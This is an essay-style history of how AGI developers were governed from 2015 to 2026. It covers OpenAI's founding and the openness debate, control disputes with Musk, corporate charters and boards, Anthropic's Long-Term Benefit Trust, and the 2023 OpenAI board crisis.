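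In June 2015, Altman tried to satisfy both complaints with a plan to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. However, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

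In 2000, Yudkowsky's worst fear was that a board of donors would overrule the engineers. Altman's proposal came close to that, since he thought the person running the team should probably not sit on the governing board. The five proposed board members were all technology entrepreneurs, and none was a public official or an AI researcher. They would have had the last word on what benefited humanity, even though the project was meant to keep power widely spread.

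By November Altman had changed the board to himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher they were recruiting from Google, with two outsiders to be added later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought the structure was not ideal and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary American company alongside a charity. His stated objection was only that paying staff a salary from the nonprofit and shares in Y Combinator would muddy their incentives.

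OpenAI began as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he had promised to cover whatever others did not provide. His early donations came to $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, Lashinsky (2015) endorsed a colleague's complaint that the project had plenty of technology celebrities but no policymakers or consumer advocates.

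Mallaby writes that for believers in a single project, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall". The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports an interview in which Musk said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, but that it had sped up the race, partly because some of its staff later left to found Anthropic. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lone team has nobody to race against, so a second team can only add to the danger of an accident. But DeepMind might not have stayed alone for long, since Facebook had tried to buy it and was hiring its own researchers. A Google monopoly also would not have addressed Musk's worry about concentrated power.

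### Whether openness made AGI safer

OpenAI's founders presented wide access to AI as protection against its misuse. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, explained the idea in an answer he drafted for *Wired* in March 2016. If many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, had attacked this reasoning in "Should AI Be Open?", an essay published six days after OpenAI's launch. He imagined thinkers of the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, and they post the instructions to every household in the world. This prevents a monopoly, but a small mistake in assembly destroys half the planet.

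Alexander's argument assumes that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Under those conditions, a careful team needs a head start. If it publishes everything, a careless team can take its latest design and skip the precautions, so the most careless developer in the world sets the pace. He accepts that if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, openness would help by stopping anyone from gaining too much power through sole possession of AI.

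On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name has not been made public sent Musk the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff, and agreed that in that case openness would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should share the benefits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruiting, and Musk replied, "Yup."

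The founders had therefore privately accepted Alexander's conclusion for the case he cared about, and disagreed with him mainly about when to stop publishing. They did not hide this completely, since Brockman also said in his draft answer to *Wired* that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology. But a plan to stop publishing later has the same weakness as Legg's plan to concentrate on safety later, because somebody has to notice when the time has come. The company also cannot take back what it has already published.

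Bostrom analysed the question more fully in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", which he circulated in 2016 and published in a journal the next year. He assessed different kinds of openness separately. Openness about safety methods and about a project's goals looked good to him in both the short and the long run. He thought sharing source code and scientific results would probably do good in the short run, because more people could use them, but might be dangerous near the arrival of advanced AI. Sharing them would shrink the leading developer's lead, which would make it harder for that developer to use safety methods that cause delay.

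The race model in which teams can see one another's capability illustrates his point. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.2 runs a 60% risk of disaster. If publication cuts the lead to 0.05, the risk rises to 90%. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the main benefit of openness, which is that a smaller lead gives the winner less power over everyone else. Bostrom thought openness would probably make a monopoly less likely, so whether to favor it depends on whether one fears an accident or a dictator more.

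In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead Tesla's AI work, told Musk that if OpenAI kept publishing but could not compete seriously with Google, it might be helping Google "for free". He argued that Google could copy any advance at once and apply it on a larger scale. By then few organisations had the hardware to use what OpenAI shared, so openness spread power only among those few.

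### Compute and the universities

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computer clusters, though well worth having, mattered less. He took a different view in his update of 12 June 2017. OpenAI (2024) published the update in full, along with a longer memo from July, in a reply to Musk's lawsuit.

A laboratory can use extra computers to run many experiments at once or one large experiment quickly. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to large, fast experiments. Until recently nobody had been able to spread a single experiment efficiently over many machines, so Google could run more experiments than a university but not much bigger ones. That advantage was small enough for an academic laboratory to compete. Researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. A laboratory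 therefore needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive.

In the July memo he tried to explain why size mattered so much. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of an experiment that runs much longer, and if it finishes sooner, they use a bigger model. The amount of computing a laboratory can fit into about ten days therefore limits what it can discover. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

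OpenAI had 600 graphics processors at the time. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Hibbard had given a similar figure in 2003, when he expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion.

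Sutskever was writing to a donor, which gave him a reason to stress what money could buy. Some of the memo's forecasts were also badly wrong. He expected researchers to solve robotics completely within three years, and OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI) by the end of August. But he was right that leading models would need rapidly growing amounts of compute.

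Universities kept contributing ideas. When a leading machine learning conference announced its decisions in January 2018, Karpathy noted that Google had submitted 83 papers, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had submitted 20 to 30 each. Universities dropped out as possible builders of AGI because building it cost too much. The founders did not argue in their emails that academics would have been less careful or public-spirited than a company.

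Sutskever concluded from his comparison with physics that OpenAI had to raise large amounts of capital and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras. Such an advantage is hard to reconcile with the founding idea that many people with similar AI would keep one another in check. The comparison could also have led him to propose shared public laboratories. When accelerators became too expensive for any one university, governments paid for laboratories such as CERN, and academics kept control of the research.

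### Brockman's three steps

On 21 July 2017, nine days after the memo, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied that he agreed completely. "We think the path must be", he wrote, and listed three steps:

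1. a nonprofit for AI research, until the end of 2017
2. a for-profit company for AI research and hardware, starting in 2018
3. a government project, with the date given as "when: ??"

Earlier thinkers had usually chosen one kind of builder and hoped it would finish the job, or had predicted that a state would seize the work against the builder's wishes. Brockman expected the right institution to change as the work advanced. His plan for OpenAI ended with a government project, which was closer to the original Manhattan Project than the private version his co-founder Altman had proposed two years earlier.

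The first change makes sense because the company would need to raise money for hardware. Brockman's reason for the second is less clear, since "must be" could express a forecast or a preference. He was answering a message about Chinese espionage, so he may have thought that only a state could protect the technology. He may also have thought that a government would insist on taking over, as Tomasik and Bostrom had predicted, or that no private group should hold such power.

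Brockman did not name the government, though he presumably meant that of the United States. He also did not say whether it would buy, hire or seize the company, or who would decide when to do so. He did not explain how a project under one government would fulfill OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity. He may have addressed some of this in the next part of the message, which OpenAI blacked out before publishing the rest.

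OpenAI released the email to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company, so the third step became public more or less by accident. The email is good evidence that in 2017 at least one leader of OpenAI, and probably two, did not expect a company to be the final builder of AGI. OpenAI did not mention this expectation in its 2018 charter or when it announced its for-profit company in 2019. One line in one email does not show that the founders had a settled plan, though. When Brockman described the next three years to Musk in January 2018, he wrote about custom hardware, a huge data centre and a larger software team, and mentioned governments only as recipients of OpenAI's advice.

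### The quarrel over an AGI dictator

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's software beat top professional players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders began negotiating over a company.

At the end of August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk's control for the first two or three years if the company guaranteed to distribute power afterwards. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

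In September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four members and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. But each new member would need the consent of all but one of the existing members. Musk's four appointees would have been a majority of the first seven and could have blocked any new member, so he could have kept control for as long as he wanted.

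On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they could not accept this. They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one. They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if ...". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they had concluded from the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him.

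Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. Yudkowsky's first plan had also relied on engineers being able to leave, but they could take the public code with them. Researchers who quit a company whose advantage lay in hardware would leave most of that advantage behind.

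Brockman and Sutskever also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of financial gain within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them to either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

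The founders discussed control of AGI again in court in 2026, in a case that Musk lost because he had sued too late. Altman testified that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he also recalled Musk suggesting that control might pass to Musk's children after Musk died. Brockman testified that Musk had said people needed to know he was in charge (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Both witnesses were defending themselves against Musk, more than eight years after the events. The 2017 emails are better evidence, and they support the main point about control but not the remark about the children.

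By then the founders doubted whether they could trust one another with AGI, as they had earlier doubted Google. Brockman and Sutskever said that some other structure could prevent a dictatorship, but they did not describe one in the letter.

### Tesla, donations and the 2018 Charter

OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being, and had to find out how much donors would give. Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, now sat on OpenAI's board, and his foundation, Open Philanthropy, had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Altman told Zilis that the move towards a for-profit had annoyed Karnofsky, who might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman suggested $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

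Altman also considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public, which worried some of OpenAI's safety staff and which Musk refused to support. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy had suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue from self-driving cars might one day pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk agreed that only Tesla had any hope of matching Google. Although he opposed control of AGI by one large company, he wanted to move OpenAI into Tesla, which he ran. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February.

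Brockman answered Musk's warning differently, calling the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He thought that to keep it, OpenAI had to try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race to build AGI.

The OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018, turned this attitude into a promise. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. Musk saw a draft and replied that it sounded fine.

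In the race model, such a promise lowers enmity, which lets both teams be more careful. The Charter was an unusual attempt by a leading developer to commit in advance to something like the mergers Armstrong and colleagues had recommended.

However, OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and took safety seriously. DeepMind was the rival most likely to be ahead in 2018, and OpenAI's founders had written to one another that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. If they still believed this, the promise did not cover DeepMind.

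The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to keep racing until that point. It argued that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affected society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also said that safety and security concerns would probably lead OpenAI to publish less of its research, which made Sutskever's private answer to Alexander official policy.

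### The capped-profit company

A nonprofit could not afford to stay at the cutting edge. In December 2018 Musk told his former colleagues that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at 0% and added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". OpenAI had blacked out the name, which Tech Emails supplies.

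In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which would employ most of OpenAI's staff and take money from investors, but the nonprofit's board would control it. OpenAI said that it expected to need many billions of dollars for computing and staff and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. It had considered becoming an ordinary company but feared that this would mean giving up its mission.

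Each investor's return was capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. A year earlier, Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 times with several large companies. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also had to sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake.

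The limit was a response to the fear that AGI would make its owners immensely rich, but it could spread wealth only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. Until then, investors who could make 100 times their money had much the same reasons as any others to want products, revenue and speed. The limit also did not affect who would give the AGI its instructions, the subject of the 2017 quarrel, which still depended on the nonprofit's board.

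Altman later told Musk that the founders had seen no alternative because they needed so much capital. The fundraising estimates from 2017 support him, since even the optimistic ones fell far short of billions a year. But OpenAI needed billions only because it had decided to compete at the frontier. A nonprofit that did safety research or advised governments could have run on donations, though it would have had to give up Altman's original aim of reaching AGI before Google.

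Until then OpenAI had rented much of its computing from Google, the company it was founded to rival. By December 2018 Altman was arranging to move that computing to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in the new company in July 2019.

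## 2017 to 2026: whether company charters and boards can be relied on

OpenAI could take billions of dollars from investors in 2019 because its nonprofit board was supposed to overrule them whenever the mission required it. Nobody knew whether such a board could do that. Over the next seven years, the actions of directors, employees, investors, state officials and a court partly answered the question. Yudkowsky had already written down a standard for developers that was much stricter than anything in a company charter.

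### Six requirements for a good project

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. He wrote it in November 2017, five months before OpenAI published its Charter, and let MIRI release it almost unedited in 2022. He complained that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join. He then set out levels for each of six qualities, starting with a token effort.

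| Quality | What he considered adequate | What he wrote about real projects in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that engineers may prepare to erase the AI if it tries to publish it. | Google's Larry Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically. Musk had wanted to open-source superhuman AI in 2015. |
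| Closure | Everyone agrees to keep dangerous research secret, and people learn only what their work requires. | DeepMind would have to close off much more of its research. |
| Operational security | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort. Staff pass government-style screening, and the AGI runs in a guarded room with no outside connection. | DeepMind would have to add this. |
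| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff aim in the long run for something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition. In the short run, their first priority is to avoid harming humanity themselves. | DeepMind and OpenAI both had a long way to go. |
| Alignment mindset | The project treats building an AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it. The technical lead can invent deep safety measures and has almost unlimited authority to use them. | Neither company had got "out of the basement". |
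| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else. | DeepMind was the obvious candidate. OpenAI had enough to attract donors and researchers. |

The demands for secrecy, security and a long lead came from Yudkowsky's forecast that the leading team would spend at least a year with an AGI it could not yet use safely. He believed anyone with the code during that period could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He thought leaked ideas would be almost as dangerous, because a careless team could use them to build an unsafe AGI with about a tenth of the labour.

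He thought command and good intentions mattered because the operators of the first safe AGI would have a veto over every later use of AGI, including any attempt at Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He expected the first safe AGI to be a limited system that carried out particular tasks under constant supervision. It could not defend anyone against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop other people from building one, and that would give them the veto. He had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition in 2004 partly to make the builder's politics matter less, but by 2017 he thought the world would have to trust the builder before anyone could try it.

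Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest requirement, because people who lack it can't tell who has it. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. He made a partial exception for Paul Christiano, the only other person he had seen attempt what he considered deep work on the whole problem. A government or donor who doubted his judgement would therefore have no independent way to check whether a project met this requirement.

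Armstrong and colleagues had recommended mergers, but Yudkowsky thought a merged project would be only as secretive and secure as the weaker partner. He saw little hope in governments either. He thought military-grade security would be excellent, but he did not trust the people in charge of any organization able to provide it. For the same reason, he warned people not to try to create a single global project.

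He guessed that DeepMind might have a chance of saving the world if a trustworthy group inside it worked in secret, with good security and the right mindset. He thought OpenAI did better safety research, but that none of it applied to a serious AGI. If he had a lot of money and wanted a serious contender to come out of OpenAI, he would pick the researchers there who could pass screening and found a separate organisation with them. Three years later a group of OpenAI researchers left to start a company, but they did not adopt his conditions.

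### What specialists asked of companies

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) found support for milder measures among a broader group of specialists. Researchers sent the survey to 92 people at AGI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices listed. Support reached 98% for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, restrictions on how customers use a model, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

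Respondents were less keen on practices that would slow a company down or involve its competitors. About 16% disagreed that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability, and 15% disagreed that they should let one another scrutinise their work. Notifying other companies had the lowest average score, 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. Two respondents independently suggested adding a clause like the one in OpenAI's Charter, under which a company would stop competing and help a rival.

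People who worked at AGI companies agreed with the list more strongly than academics did (an average of 1.54 versus 1.16). The companies may have been unusually willing to change, or the items may have been vague enough to commit them to very little. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. The survey covered only how AGI companies should behave, so a respondent who thought such companies should not exist had no way to say so.

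### The case for working inside a company

Most safety researchers did not wait for a project that met Yudkowsky's standard. By 2022 two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two leading developers. Those who defended this arrangement expected somebody to build AGI anyway, and thought they could do the most good by making that developer more careful. They argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly slow down the ones that cared about safety, and might hand the lead to Facebook or China. Hassabis had also said that DeepMind might pause when its systems approached superintelligence so that the world's best minds could analyse them, and safety researchers on his staff would be well placed to remind him of this.

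They also wanted access to the strongest models. Evan Hubinger, one of the specialists McLean interviewed, defended MIRI's theoretical work by saying that researchers previously had no highly capable general models to experiment on. Now that they had such models, he thought the best work was all empirical. Companies own those models and decide how much outsiders may examine them. An academic can study the inner workings of a weaker open model, but may miss problems that appear only in stronger ones.

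A leading company can also set norms for the others. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. This supports the argument, but governments had also begun to ask for such policies, and a company can copy the format while adopting weaker requirements.

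At least five of McLean's 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, said that if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change, "you might think that something was going wrong". Jamie Bernardi defended OpenAI, saying its wide release of ChatGPT had given people experience of AI and made politicians pay attention.

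Three interviewees thought the field had become too close to the companies. Researchers at these companies might want their employer to reach AGI first, and their contracts limited what they could say about the company, in some cases for life. Adam Gleave wanted more people to work on safety at places independent of the companies, such as universities. The case for working at a company is therefore weaker if the job changes researchers' judgement more than they influence the company.

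### Anthropic's founding and its trust

Dario Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky about transparency in 2013, later led research at OpenAI. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues who thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. They founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2022 it raised $580 million, mostly from people connected with effective altruism.

Critics objected that another strong competitor would make the others hurry. The simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this objection, but it cannot represent the founders' main argument, that a more careful company would change how the others behaved.

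Both sides could cite Anthropic's handling of its first product. The company had a version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back because it did not want to speed up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic had shown restraint, but this delayed powerful chatbots very little because a rival released one first. Within another year Anthropic was competing to have the strongest model on the market.

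The founders also tried to limit what investors could make them do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the business. The law leaves the balancing to the directors, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of shares, created in 2023 for a trust with five trustees who would have no financial interest in the company. These shares let the trust elect some of the directors, and eventually most of them.

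According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would start with one of Anthropic's five board seats and gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain major decisions. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but the trustees of this one must serve a purpose.

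A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the detailed rules, so outsiders could not tell how many shareholders would have to agree. Even if shareholders did not intervene, the trustees could reverse a decision only indirectly, by replacing directors and hoping that the new ones would reverse it in time.

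### DeepMind asks Google for independence

DeepMind's founders spent years seeking similar protection from Google, which already owned the company. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had asked Google for an independent legal structure and had considered one used by nonprofits. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, managers told staff that DeepMind planned to separate from Google. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations had ended. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

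DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power in 2014, when Facebook also wanted to buy the company. After the sale, Google owned the research and the computers and paid for DeepMind's losses, which were £477 million in 2019. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would still have owned the rest of the company. They had sold control in return for compute, and when they later asked for some control back, they had nothing of comparable value to offer.

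In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both. This gave him far more influence over Google's AI than he would have had running a separate research institute. It also tied him more closely to Google's products, and no group outside Google's management gained the power to refuse a project.

### OpenAI's board removes Altman

OpenAI's board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders had wanted. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the company's chief executive without asking investors or anyone else. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Four days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

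More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had doubted that being able to leave would give anyone much power over a company close to AGI. But Microsoft already had its own computers and rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the threat was credible. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter.

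The employees had several reasons to want Altman back. Many trusted him, and the board had hardly explained its decision. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably fall through if the company collapsed. The 2019 limits on directors' financial stakes did not apply to staff, so the employees' interests were close to those of the investors whom the board was supposed to be able to resist.

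An independent review later concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. A board with clear evidence that a model was dangerous might keep more of the staff on its side, but it would have to persuade them quickly, perhaps without revealing confidential information. The directors of 2023 had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they did not persuade the staff and could not keep the company running without him.

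According to press reports, the directors also asked Dario Amodei during the crisis about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. With its staff threatening to leave, the board could not have carried out the sort of merger that OpenAI had imagined in its Charter.

Safety researchers had much less leverage than the staff as a whole. In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to study how to control superintelligence, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, *Vox* reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped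 the requirement after the report, which suggests that publicity could change the company's behaviour when safety researchers inside it could not.

### The 2025 restructuring

Investors had reason to want a simpler company after the crisis. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable programmes but would no longer control it. Some investors had negotiated the right to reduce their funding or ask for money back if the conversion did not happen.

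In April 2025 a group of former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that the charity held control over AGI for the public, so no payment in shares could make up for losing it. In May OpenAI said that, after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general, it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after all.

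OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, which removed the 2019 cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee within the Foundation can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

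State officials could bargain over OpenAI's structure because the organisation had begun as a charity and they had a duty to protect charitable property. They would have had no comparable claim on an ordinary start-up. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the resulting structure was stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thought it was hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

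OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, whom Yudkowsky singled out in 2017, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. His seat gives an alignment researcher some oversight, but far less power than the technical command Yudkowsky wanted such a person to have.

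Normally, Altman or someone he chooses still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The safety committee has to step in to stop a release. A future sale of shares to the public may also put pressure on the agreement. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify it.

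### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

In May 2026 Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he had sued too late. The verdict did not decide whether the company had betrayed the purpose for which he and others had funded it, so donors to future safety-minded nonprofits still don't know how far a court would hold founders to their stated purpose.

The time limit is a particular problem for this kind of promise. OpenAI changed in stages: it published less, created a company, took money from Microsoft, and then removed the cap on returns. A donor who sues after the first stage may be unable to prove harm, and one who waits for proof may miss the deadline. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the mission, since he had wanted to control OpenAI himself and by then ran a competing AI company. The attorneys general had neither problem, and they obtained more in negotiation than Musk did at trial.

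### Two new attempts

Sutskever responded to his experience at OpenAI by founding another company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. It had no products to sell yet, and the founders announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. A company with no customers can postpone a release without losing revenue, which Anthropic and OpenAI can't do.

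Investors provided $1 billion within three months and valued the company at $32 billion by April 2025, so they clearly expected a large return eventually. The founders announced no controlling nonprofit and no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, which left outsiders to rely on Sutskever's judgement. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and that November Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what was coming. If he acts on this, Safe Superintelligence will need products after all.

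Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who established modern machine learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. Developers could use it to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. The idea resembles the tool that Karnofsky recommended to the Singularity Institute in 2012.

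LawZero has no shareholders to resist, but it has very little money by the standards of the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. LawZero can still be useful if a safe predictor turns out to be much cheaper to build than a leading agent, or if a government or large company pays for a bigger version. Somebody would also have to make agent developers use the predictor, since a safeguard that refuses risky actions will sometimes make their products less useful.

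### Anthropic sells shares to the public

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, with an expected value of about $1.5 trillion. A public company normally has to satisfy its shareholders because they can vote out its directors, but Anthropic set itself up so that its shareholders cannot do this.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who holds the votes. The trust elects a majority of the directors, now four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees receive shares that let them vote on a limited set of questions. The ordinary shares available to the public can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares. Bostrom's 2025 proposal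 for AGI companies that anyone can invest in would spread wealth through shares like those available to the public, but such shares give their owners almost no say in what the company does.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the unusual conditions on the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. No single founder can therefore control the company through this share, a limit Brockman and Sutskever had demanded of Musk in 2017. The trust's power to choose directors has no expiry date.

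It is still unclear how secure the trust is. According to Fortune, a paper comparing the two companies rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the share sale made the trust safer from outside investors but left it exposed to the people whose decisions it was meant to check. The events of 2023 at OpenAI suggest that founders and employees are quite likely to take the same side.

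The trust has also failed to use all its power. One of its appointees left Anthropic's board in May 2026, and loops noted in October that the trustees had not filled the seat. The vacancy ended the trust's majority, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie.

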